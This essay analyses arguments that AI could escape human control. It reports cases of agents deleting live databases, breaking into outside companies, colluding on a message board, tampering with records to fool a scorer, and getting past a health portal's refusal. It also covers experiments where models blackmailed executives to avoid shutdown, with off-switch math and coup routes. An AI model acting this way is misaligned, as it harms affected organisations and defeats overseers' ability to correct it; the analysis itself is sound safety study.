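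Today's language models are much less literal than the genies and enchanted brooms in Wiener's illustrations. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they can usually infer that a bottle manufacturer wants to sell the bottles, and we should expect fewer crude misunderstandings. But a model can infer what someone wants and still not act on it. The models that Shao and colleagues tested could work out what a user needed, yet a record of good ratings for a harmful shortcut often changed what they did.

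The premise about unforeseen routes has the best evidence of the six. Samuel's program found weights he hadn't chosen, and the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied learned to keep prices high in a way nobody had programmed. Bengio and colleagues add that more computing power makes small gaps in a goal more dangerous, because the system can search more ways to exploit them. In the extreme case, which they call reward tampering, a system takes control of the mechanism that scores it and gives itself the highest score. They report that one leading developer had already seen a model try this and fail.

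However, an unforeseen route does no harm if the system has no permission to take it, as with IMDA's read-only agent. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that controlling AI needs no technical breakthrough. But people give agents wide authority because narrow authority makes them less useful. Bengio and colleagues point out that internet access alone is very wide authority, since the head of an organisation could do the whole job remotely. Strict limits are therefore a strong answer for an agent with one well-defined task, but a weaker one for an assistant that must handle whatever its user asks.

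### Whether a machine would resist being stopped

Bengio and colleagues take the fourth premise from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that without special precautions, even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any final goal. He called this general idea instrumental convergence.

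Invented numbers make the reasoning easier to check. Suppose an agent scores 100 points if it finishes a task and nothing otherwise, and there is a 5% chance that a person will stop it first. If it leaves the off-switch alone, it can expect 95 points. If it can disable the switch at a cost of 1 point, it can expect 99. In general, disabling the switch pays whenever

p × V > c

where p is the chance of interruption, V the value of finishing and c the cost of preventing the interruption. The agent needs no fear of death and no dislike of people for this to hold.

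The calculation also shows that the premise assumes no penalty for touching the switch. If the designer subtracts 10 points for touching it, the agent gets only 89 points by disabling it and does better to leave it alone. But if the designer forgot to penalise persuasion, the agent might instead persuade the person not to press the switch, so the problem of incomplete goals comes back.

Better alignment, meaning better methods of giving AI systems the goals people want them to have, might remove the incentive. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, analyses an agent that is unsure what the person wants. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth 100 points to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth minus 100. Going ahead has an expected value of 60 points. Letting a well-informed person veto the plan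 has an expected value of 80, because the person would stop it only if it was bad. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. It loses that reason if the person makes the wrong call more than one time in five, or if the agent becomes certain that its plan is good. Bengio and colleagues maintain that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals reliably, and this would include giving it the right kind of uncertainty.

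More fundamentally, trained models may not pursue goals in this sense at all. A language model learns to continue text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Its behaviour varies with the wording of a request, and much of what it does in one conversation has no effect on the next. Such a system may have many habits and no single score that it tries to raise, in which case the off-switch calculation doesn't describe it.

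Bengio and colleagues offer several answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, pushes it towards behaving as though it had a score to maximise. Imitation could have the same result, because people protect themselves, and a model that learned from their writing may copy this without working out that it is useful. Some people might also deliberately give a system a drive to survive. Bengio and colleagues also cite experiments in which models deceived people when deception served a goal. Researchers designed those tests to elicit such behaviour, so the results show that models can deceive people but not that they have a stable drive to do so. The incidents of 2025 and 2026, described in the next section, are better evidence about ordinary use. This is still the most doubtful premise for the systems of 2026, though it could become stronger as companies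 train agents for longer tasks and reward them for overcoming obstacles.

### How a simple program outran its operators

On 1 August 2012, an order router cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital over 460 million dollars. The router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. It did not learn and had no goals of its own. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case, describes the sequence of events.

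Knight stopped using one feature of the router in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Two years later it moved the function that counted how much of an order had been filled, and didn't retest the old feature. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old feature, so when trading began, the eighth server ran the old feature without its counter and kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

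Staff had several chances to catch the error. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but the company hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. As trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router, and the monitoring screen didn't display limits or sound an alarm. The router kept trading while engineers looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started the old feature on those servers too.

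The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The router was not hard to understand, and a few days of study would have revealed the fault, but Knight had less than an hour. Wiener's point about time therefore holds even for a machine that cannot learn.

The case also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because ordinary engineering controls that Knight hadn't used could have prevented the failure. The SEC found that a check by a second technician could have revealed the missed server. An automatic comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router might have stopped the trading within seconds. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a system traded on leftover test data. It fixed that system but didn't check whether others had similar weaknesses.

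People would find it harder to notice a problem if the system hid it. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent weaker than the people around it would have reason to appear cooperative until it was strong enough to act openly, and they compare this "treacherous turn" to a well-planned coup. Knight's router hid nothing, so the case is not evidence for that part of the argument.

### Whether the damage would be permanent

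Judging by Anthropic's sample of tool calls, most of what agents do today can be repaired, and a deployer can require human approval for the rest. Even Knight's losses had a limit, because people could still disconnect the router and the company could raise money. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building up this kind of resilience, so that society can absorb failures it didn't foresee.

Bengio and colleagues think that resilience depends on a balance of power. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because neither can attack without risking its own destruction. A much more capable AI system would have no such reason for restraint, and they compare people facing such a system to native species displaced by an invasive one. One objection is that an AI system depends on power stations, chip factories and repair crews, which people run. They answer that it could pay people, influence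 leaders or hack infrastructure while it still needed human labour. This seems possible for a system much more capable than any that exists, but it would have to succeed against many people and institutions at once, any of which might respond.

### Which premises an accident needs, and which a catastrophe

The table compares the Knight case with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a government gives command of real weapons to Wiener's machine trained on war games. The second is a permanent loss of control of the kind that Bengio and colleagues describe.

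| Premise | Knight Capital | War machine | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation pays | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Goals leave things out | Not needed | Needed | Needed, unless someone gives the system a harmful goal |
| Unforeseen routes | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Access, resources and freedom from interruption | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| People notice too late | Needed | Needed | Needed |
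| Effects cannot be undone | Only in part | Needed | Needed |

An ordinary accident requires little more than delegation, a fault and a slow response, and nobody seriously doubts that these occur together. A catastrophe doesn't always require a machine that resists correction. If people give a badly trained system authority over nuclear weapons, its first serious mistake could cause a catastrophe before anyone can correct it. The premise about self-protection is necessary only for the scenario in which people try to correct the system and can't. It isn't needed for a slower loss of influence, discussed in a later section, in which institutions gradually come to depend on machines.

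A person's estimate therefore depends heavily on how likely they think machines are to protect themselves. If someone gives each of the six premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is about 26%. Lowering only the fourth premise to 10% reduces the total to about 3%. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the further assumption that the system is capable enough to win a conflict with people.

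Even a 3% chance would be high for an outcome that could include human extinction. Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that when the harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is, people should evaluate the risk carefully before taking it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in oliviahelens's summary, that drastic measures against superintelligent AI will make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would make reducing the uncertainty itself a policy goal. How much precaution is justified depends on how much harm it does if the danger isn't real. Restricting one payment agent does little harm, while halting a whole line of research could do a lot.

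### A capable system that does not act

Bengio and colleagues describe agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it is directed towards goals, and what it can do in the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have as little goal-directedness and ability to act as possible.

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. If a user asked whether a drug would lower blood pressure, the system would weigh the competing theories and might answer "70%", with its reasons. Its training would reward accurate probabilities, not results in the world, so it would have no incentive to favor a particular answer. To avoid predictions that cause their own outcomes, such as an election forecast that sways voters,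 users could ask what would happen if the system didn't exist.

Bengio and colleagues claim that more computing power would make such a system safer, because its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computation brings the system closer to it. They say that more computing power helps reward-seeking agents, by contrast, to find loopholes. The safety claim is theoretical, since the paper sets out a research plan and doesn't report a finished system to test against today's agents.

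They foresee three uses: helping scientists, helping researchers build more advanced AI safely, and acting as a guardrail on agents that other people build. In the third use, the system would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. The limit would have to be set carefully, because an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, would cause about ten harmful events a day while staying within a limit of one in a thousand. People would also have to decide which harms the guardrail should look for, and they could leave some out, just as they do when they state a goal.

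Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn the system into an agent. A user would ask it how to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program could do the same without a person, and the competition they blame for the current rush towards agents would give companies a reason to write one. They therefore also want technical guardrails, security measures and legal rules.

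## What AI agents have done with the authority they were given

Before 2025, the argument that machines could escape correction rested mostly on thought experiments and on programs such as Knight Capital's order router. Since then, AI agents have deleted companies' databases, broken into the computers of organisations unrelated to their work, and opened government files closed to the public. Five cases are documented well enough to compare.

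Much of that evidence comes from the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out its next step. When investigators report that an agent "realised" or "believed" something, they mean that the agent wrote it in that text.

### More access than the job needed

In July 2025 the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose tools build software from plain-language descriptions. The agent could change the project's live database as well as its code. During a freeze, when nothing in the live system was supposed to change, the agent deleted the database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it by hand, according to Fortune (2025), whose account is based largely on his own posts.

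Nothing stopped this agent from deleting the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. It also improved its undo function and started work on a planning-only mode. These remedies suggest that the freeze had been only an instruction, which IMDA warns a model may "forget". When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked, but this is poor evidence of the cause. A language model will produce a plausible answer to almost any question, and this one had just been wrong about the data.

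PocketOS sells software for running car-rental businesses. In late April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job for the company in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. When the agent hit a mismatch in its login details, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume instead of stopping to ask, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). The volume held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours.

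The agent got its authority from an access token, a stored code that works like a key, which it found on the user's machine. The token opened everything in the customer's account, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives the version of events from Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway also issues tokens for a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that customers could not easily tell which kind to pick. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because a single request could erase the data without any confirmation. Railway accepts that point and now holds such deletions for 48 hours so that customers can undo them. Early reports said that the agent had destroyed the backups, but Abdelwahab writes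 that they had only disappeared from view and that Railway recovered everything.

Neither accident required a very capable AI system, and narrower permissions would have prevented both, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But a conventional script would have stopped at PocketOS's login error. The agent instead looked for another way to finish the job, and that ability is much of the reason people buy agents.

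### A false picture of the situation

After OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a Claude model had entered the real systems of outside organisations. Three organisations were affected. The task was a standard hacking exercise in which the model has to find a secret hidden on another machine. The instructions said that everything was simulated and that the model had no internet access, and they set no limits on where to look. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

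The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from one company and reached several hundred rows of its live data. In all four of its runs the chain of thought eventually identified the system as real. None of the four stopped for that reason, and in two of them the model argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.
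- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Early on, it wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose login details the model then used. The registry's own defences removed the package after about an hour.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself when it concluded that the company was real.

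Anthropic calls these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the internal model quite well but fits Opus 4.7 badly, because a false belief can't excuse what an agent does after correcting that belief. Anthropic also notes, with due caution, that only the newest model stopped, which would be good news if the result held up over more than six runs.

Anthropic did not find the incidents until 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July had not detected anything themselves.

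### Past a known limit

The break-in that prompted Anthropic's review was much larger and involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data sets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and return a secret code as proof. Its instructions said that any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It left off many of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

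METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand joined.

The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the exercises had no solution, so agents had worked out the secret codes by cheating. After reading a paper about ExploitGym, they inferred that the scorer would check how they got each code. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

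The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging system. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already publicly released, also copied private test data to a public page. Many runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. Other activity continued inside OpenAI's network until 19 July, when a security alert led staff to stop the tests.

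These agents did not mistake a real company for a simulated one. METR concludes that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but took part because they expected the results to be useful to the group and tended to help other agents. One wrote that the action was "arguably unauthorized" and then went ahead, while a few others refused.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for shortcuts, and the training reinforced this. Impossible tasks made it worse. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved. This is the kind of misspecification Bengio and colleagues describe, because the reward depended on the result and not on how the agent got it.

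Like Knight Capital's staff, OpenAI failed to act on early warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that models were getting out of their test environments. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using a message board. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing there.

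Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own technical account, judged the agent less harshly. He told Fortune (2026) that it "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped what it could do. That is evidence against malice, but a machine can do damage without it, as in Wiener's example of the bottle factory, and Hugging Face still had to repair its systems.

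The Australian case matters because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. In an internal test on 18 June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine. A statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, blocked its access to some of the information. The agent got round the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual patient data.

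Nobody noticed the agent's activity for 54 days. OpenAI found it on 11 August while searching its records for misbehaviour, and told the government on 10 September through a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay and said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later revealed emails and texts that showed delays in Canberra as well. The harm was small, but an agent that tries to get around a refusal while looking up health statistics could do the same in almost any office job.

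### Instructions from somebody else

An attacker can also make an agent act against its user's wishes by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. This is called prompt injection. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed that a stranger's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak information its user could access. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

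None of the five cases began with an outside attack, but a human attacker with access to the Hugging Face agents' message board could perhaps have steered one of them as easily as another agent did. OpenAI reports that the agent had written, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." When another agent then posted the word "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust instructions from anyone who has no authority to give them.

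### Evidence from experiments

An incident shows what an AI agent can do, but researchers have to run the same situation many times to learn how often it happens and under what conditions. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) did this with 16 models from several developers, placing them in invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the model could read and send a company's email, and the messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Explicit instructions against such conduct reduced Claude Opus 4's rate to 37%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict with the company's aims, the models almost never misbehaved.

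This is the most direct evidence that a model may resist being stopped, but the researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement. Anthropic also said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested advanced models under more realistic conditions. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, so the misunderstanding with Irregular cannot explain this case.

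AISI later compared two OpenAI models in a full simulation. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives some reason to doubt that newer models will show more restraint. However, the figures count only completed attacks, so they reflect both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds, and part of the gap may come from Astra's greater skill. For deciding whether to deploy Astra, the combined figure is more useful than either rate alone.

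OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### Which premises the cases support

All five cases support the premise that people delegate because it benefits them. The table compares them on the other five premises of the loss-of-control argument.

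| Case | Goal left something out | Unforeseen route | Sought access or resisted interruption | People noticed too late | Effects permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No, the freeze was explicit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes | Used a key it found | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's tests | Yes, no limits on where to look | Yes | Took login details | Yes, by up to three months | In part |
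| Hugging Face | Yes, in training | Yes | Sought access on a large scale | Yes | In part |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | Yes | Got past a refusal | Yes, by 54 days | In part |

"In part" refers to exposed information. A company can rebuild a server and change its passwords, but it can't make someone forget what they read in a file. Otherwise, the last column offers little support for the argument that autonomous AI could cause a catastrophe, since people could contain whatever damage these agents did.

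The agents sought power over their surroundings but showed little attachment to their own survival, which gives mixed support to the premise about access and interruption. The Hugging Face agents collected login details and computing resources that they did not need for their own exercises, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict. At least 20% of the agents METR studied also showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it on a small scale. Their aim was to fool the scorer, however, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the others, whereas the off-switch calculation predicts that an agent that cares only about finishing its task will avoid being shut down.

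### Why sceptics discount this evidence

Sceptics can fairly object that many of these agents ran without their usual protection. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding a model in ChatGPT can reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. Both companies are judging their own products, but their claims are plausible. Those claims do not cover Replit or PocketOS, whose agents were commercial products in ordinary use. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave some failures. If 1% of 50,000 unprotected runs went wrong, the same number of protected runs would produce about five failures instead of 500.

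The tests also made hacking more likely by telling models to hack. This explains much of what happened in Anthropic's cases and the Hugging Face case, but none of what happened with the Medicare portal. Models may also act differently when their reasoning identifies a situation as a test, which makes it harder to predict their behavior in ordinary work from test results, whether good or bad.

A more serious problem is selection, because the public hears about the agent that deleted a database and not about the thousands that updated one correctly. Anthropic's review is a rare exception because it gives the total. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The accounts of Replit and PocketOS each describe one bad session and give no figure for the sessions that went well, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Even Anthropic's rate applies only to its own tests and is not the chance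 that an office agent will misbehave on a given day.

But selection can also hide failures. Anthropic's six runs went unnoticed until it searched for them, and so did the Medicare breach. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log them systematically and outside researchers to investigate the worst. Until that happens, the known cases give a minimum number of failures and very little idea of the rate.

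Independent investigation has limits as well. METR's team, which included a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period the team could examine and could remove confidential details from the report. The records were so long that the team gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had misled the team, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

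## Automated institutions and the loss of human influence

The agents that broke into Hugging Face and deleted PocketOS's data did things their owners did not want. A machine can also do great harm by doing exactly what an institution built it to do. People can still switch such a machine off, so this is not a loss of control. But the people it harms may have no say in that decision, and the people in charge may be happy with the results.

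### Welfare offices without people

In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (2019), Philip Alston, then the United Nations' independent expert on poverty, warned governments against stumbling "zombie-like, into a digital welfare dystopia". He feared that states would match data without limits to punish the smallest irregularity in a benefit claimant's record, while leaving the well-off alone. They would also watch claimants around the clock and set conditions on what they eat and drink, and even on their choices about having children. Alston stressed that governments choose such systems, often while cutting budgets, and then present them as neutral technology. He acknowledged that he concentrated on the risks because the benefits already had many advocates, so his report doesn't show how often digital welfare goes well.

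In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on a system called MiDAS, which it hoped would let it cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. MiDAS compared what employers reported with what claimants had declared, and sent a questionnaire when the two differed. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system automatically classed claimants as having committed fraud if they didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It did the same to anyone who ticked certain boxes, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information. Fraud requires intent, which the program had no way to judge. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for repayment, with a penalty of up to four times the amount. It then intercepted tax refunds,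 and the agency could take part of the person's wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the case is named, stopped drawing benefits in 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She says she never saw it. A year later the agency demanded $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty because she had not replied. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, as many people would after their benefits ended.

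A later review found that 85% of the 40,195 cases MiDAS decided alone were wrong, or about 34,000 false findings in less than two years (Charette, 2018, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*). The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review that covered only some of the cases (Michigan Public, 2016, *State review*). People had some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were also wrong. Human involvement may have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But it couldn't help much, because staff who decided a case used the same logic trees (fixed chains of yes-or-no rules) as the program.

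The agency had little incentive to look for errors. Charette writes that its income from fraud findings and fines rose from around 3 million dollars to more than 69 million in little over a year. According to a 2021 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. By then, some people it had wrongly accused were losing their homes or going bankrupt. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 40,000 people were falsely accused. In January 2024, a state court approved 20 million dollars for some 3,000 of them.

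Australia's Robodebt scheme, which started in 2015, looked for old overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a man earned 13,000 dollars in six months of work, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging gives him an income of 500 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 for which he truthfully reported none. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 dollars a fortnight, he appears to owe 200 dollars for each of those 13 fortnights, or 2,600 dollars, when he owes nothing. The government left it to people in his position to prove this, perhaps with payslips several years old.

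By the end of 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the lawyers' magazine LSJ. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members repeatedly rejected the use of averaging, but the scheme continued until 2019. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at over 1.7 billion Australian dollars, claimed from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Prime Minister Albanese's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

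Neither system learned from data. The judge in the Cahoo case described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel said that Robodebt used no AI at all, only human decisions applied at scale (Centre for Augmented Reasoning, 2023). MiDAS had almost nothing to decide, but it could take a family's tax refund. These scandals show what an institution can do with any machine once it gives that machine authority over people's money and makes the machine's decisions hard to contest, but they don't prove that AI makes unjust decisions.

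A modern language model might have avoided some of the errors, since it could have read a claimant's explanation that the mistake was innocent, but it would not have changed the agency's rule that treated a failure to reply as fraud. Laws that cover only AI could also miss such systems. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover MiDAS. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) argues that the same legal safeguards should apply to simple automation and AI, which seems right, because a person who has lost a benefit needs a way to appeal in either case.

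### When institutions no longer need people

Officials sometimes soften a bad rule. Alston reports that after Ontario, Canada, automated welfare decisions in 2014, caseworkers resorted to subterfuge to get claimants fair treatment. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that much of what makes societies bearable depends on having people inside their institutions. People influence governments and companies deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But governments and companies also need people to do their work, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting, and that it is hard to appreciate because every society so far has had it.

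A state that depends on taxes has a reason to help its citizens earn. It also relies on soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and on officials, who can use their discretion. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and did the work of soldiers, police and officials, the state would lose these reasons to care what its citizens want. Companies would also have less reason to respond to what people want. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy, and workers have received around 60% of its output for more than a century, so businesses now mostly pay people to make things for other people. These changes could happen without anyone planning them, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose customers to one that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals.

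Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in how the economy and the state develop. In absolute disempowerment, they can't get enough land, energy or food because AI-run businesses use those resources more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could plausibly end in human extinction.

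The argument requires AI to replace people in almost all work, which earlier machines never did. Weaving machines and calculators took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may be able to do the new tasks as well. A critique titled *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people would keep the work that gives them bargaining power. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect is a weaker objection, because a gradual loss of influence can take decades. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, good wages in the next few years would not be reassuring, but the theory would also be difficult to test in time.

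Even if AI did most of the work, states might still listen to people they don't need. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens, and tend to be less responsive to them. Political scientists dispute this pattern. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote. These cases show that voting can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. However, pensioners and Norwegians live in states that still run on human officials and soldiers, so these cases can't show what would happen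 if AI replaced them too.

Citizens might also use an institution they still control to repair another, for instance by voting to tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would only move the problem, because the government would no longer depend on citizens for its income, while citizens would depend on the government for theirs. This dependence is a good reason to be careful about how the money is paid, but it doesn't prove that redistribution would fail. Millions of people already depend on public pensions, and that has made many of them more determined to vote. Giving people shares in AI companies would make them less dependent on the government's goodwill, though they would still need courts to protect their property.

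Kulveit and colleagues think that society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if each AI system reliably followed its user's instructions. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and public opinion, and capable AI systems working for a tobacco company would have made its lobbying more effective. Smokers could have used AI advisers too, but probably with much less money behind them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the drift, for example by tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

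### Rulers who need few helpers

If AI systems do obey their owners, the influence that most people lose may pass to a few, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing or abusing power has always required the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, an attempt to overthrow the Soviet leadership collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A ruler with AI systems to do the work of soldiers, analysts and officials would need far fewer people to cooperate.

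Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or a company's leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that one person.
- Someone with access to the training could build a secret loyalty into a model, which governments and armies would then use without knowing it.
- A small group could be the only one with access to the strongest systems, and use them to plan a takeover or carry out cyberattacks.

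An illegal plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. Suppose, for illustration, that each participant has a 1% chance of exposing it. If the plot needs 500 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If AI reduces the number to 20, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but one refusal often encourages others, which makes large plots even more fragile when people are free to talk.

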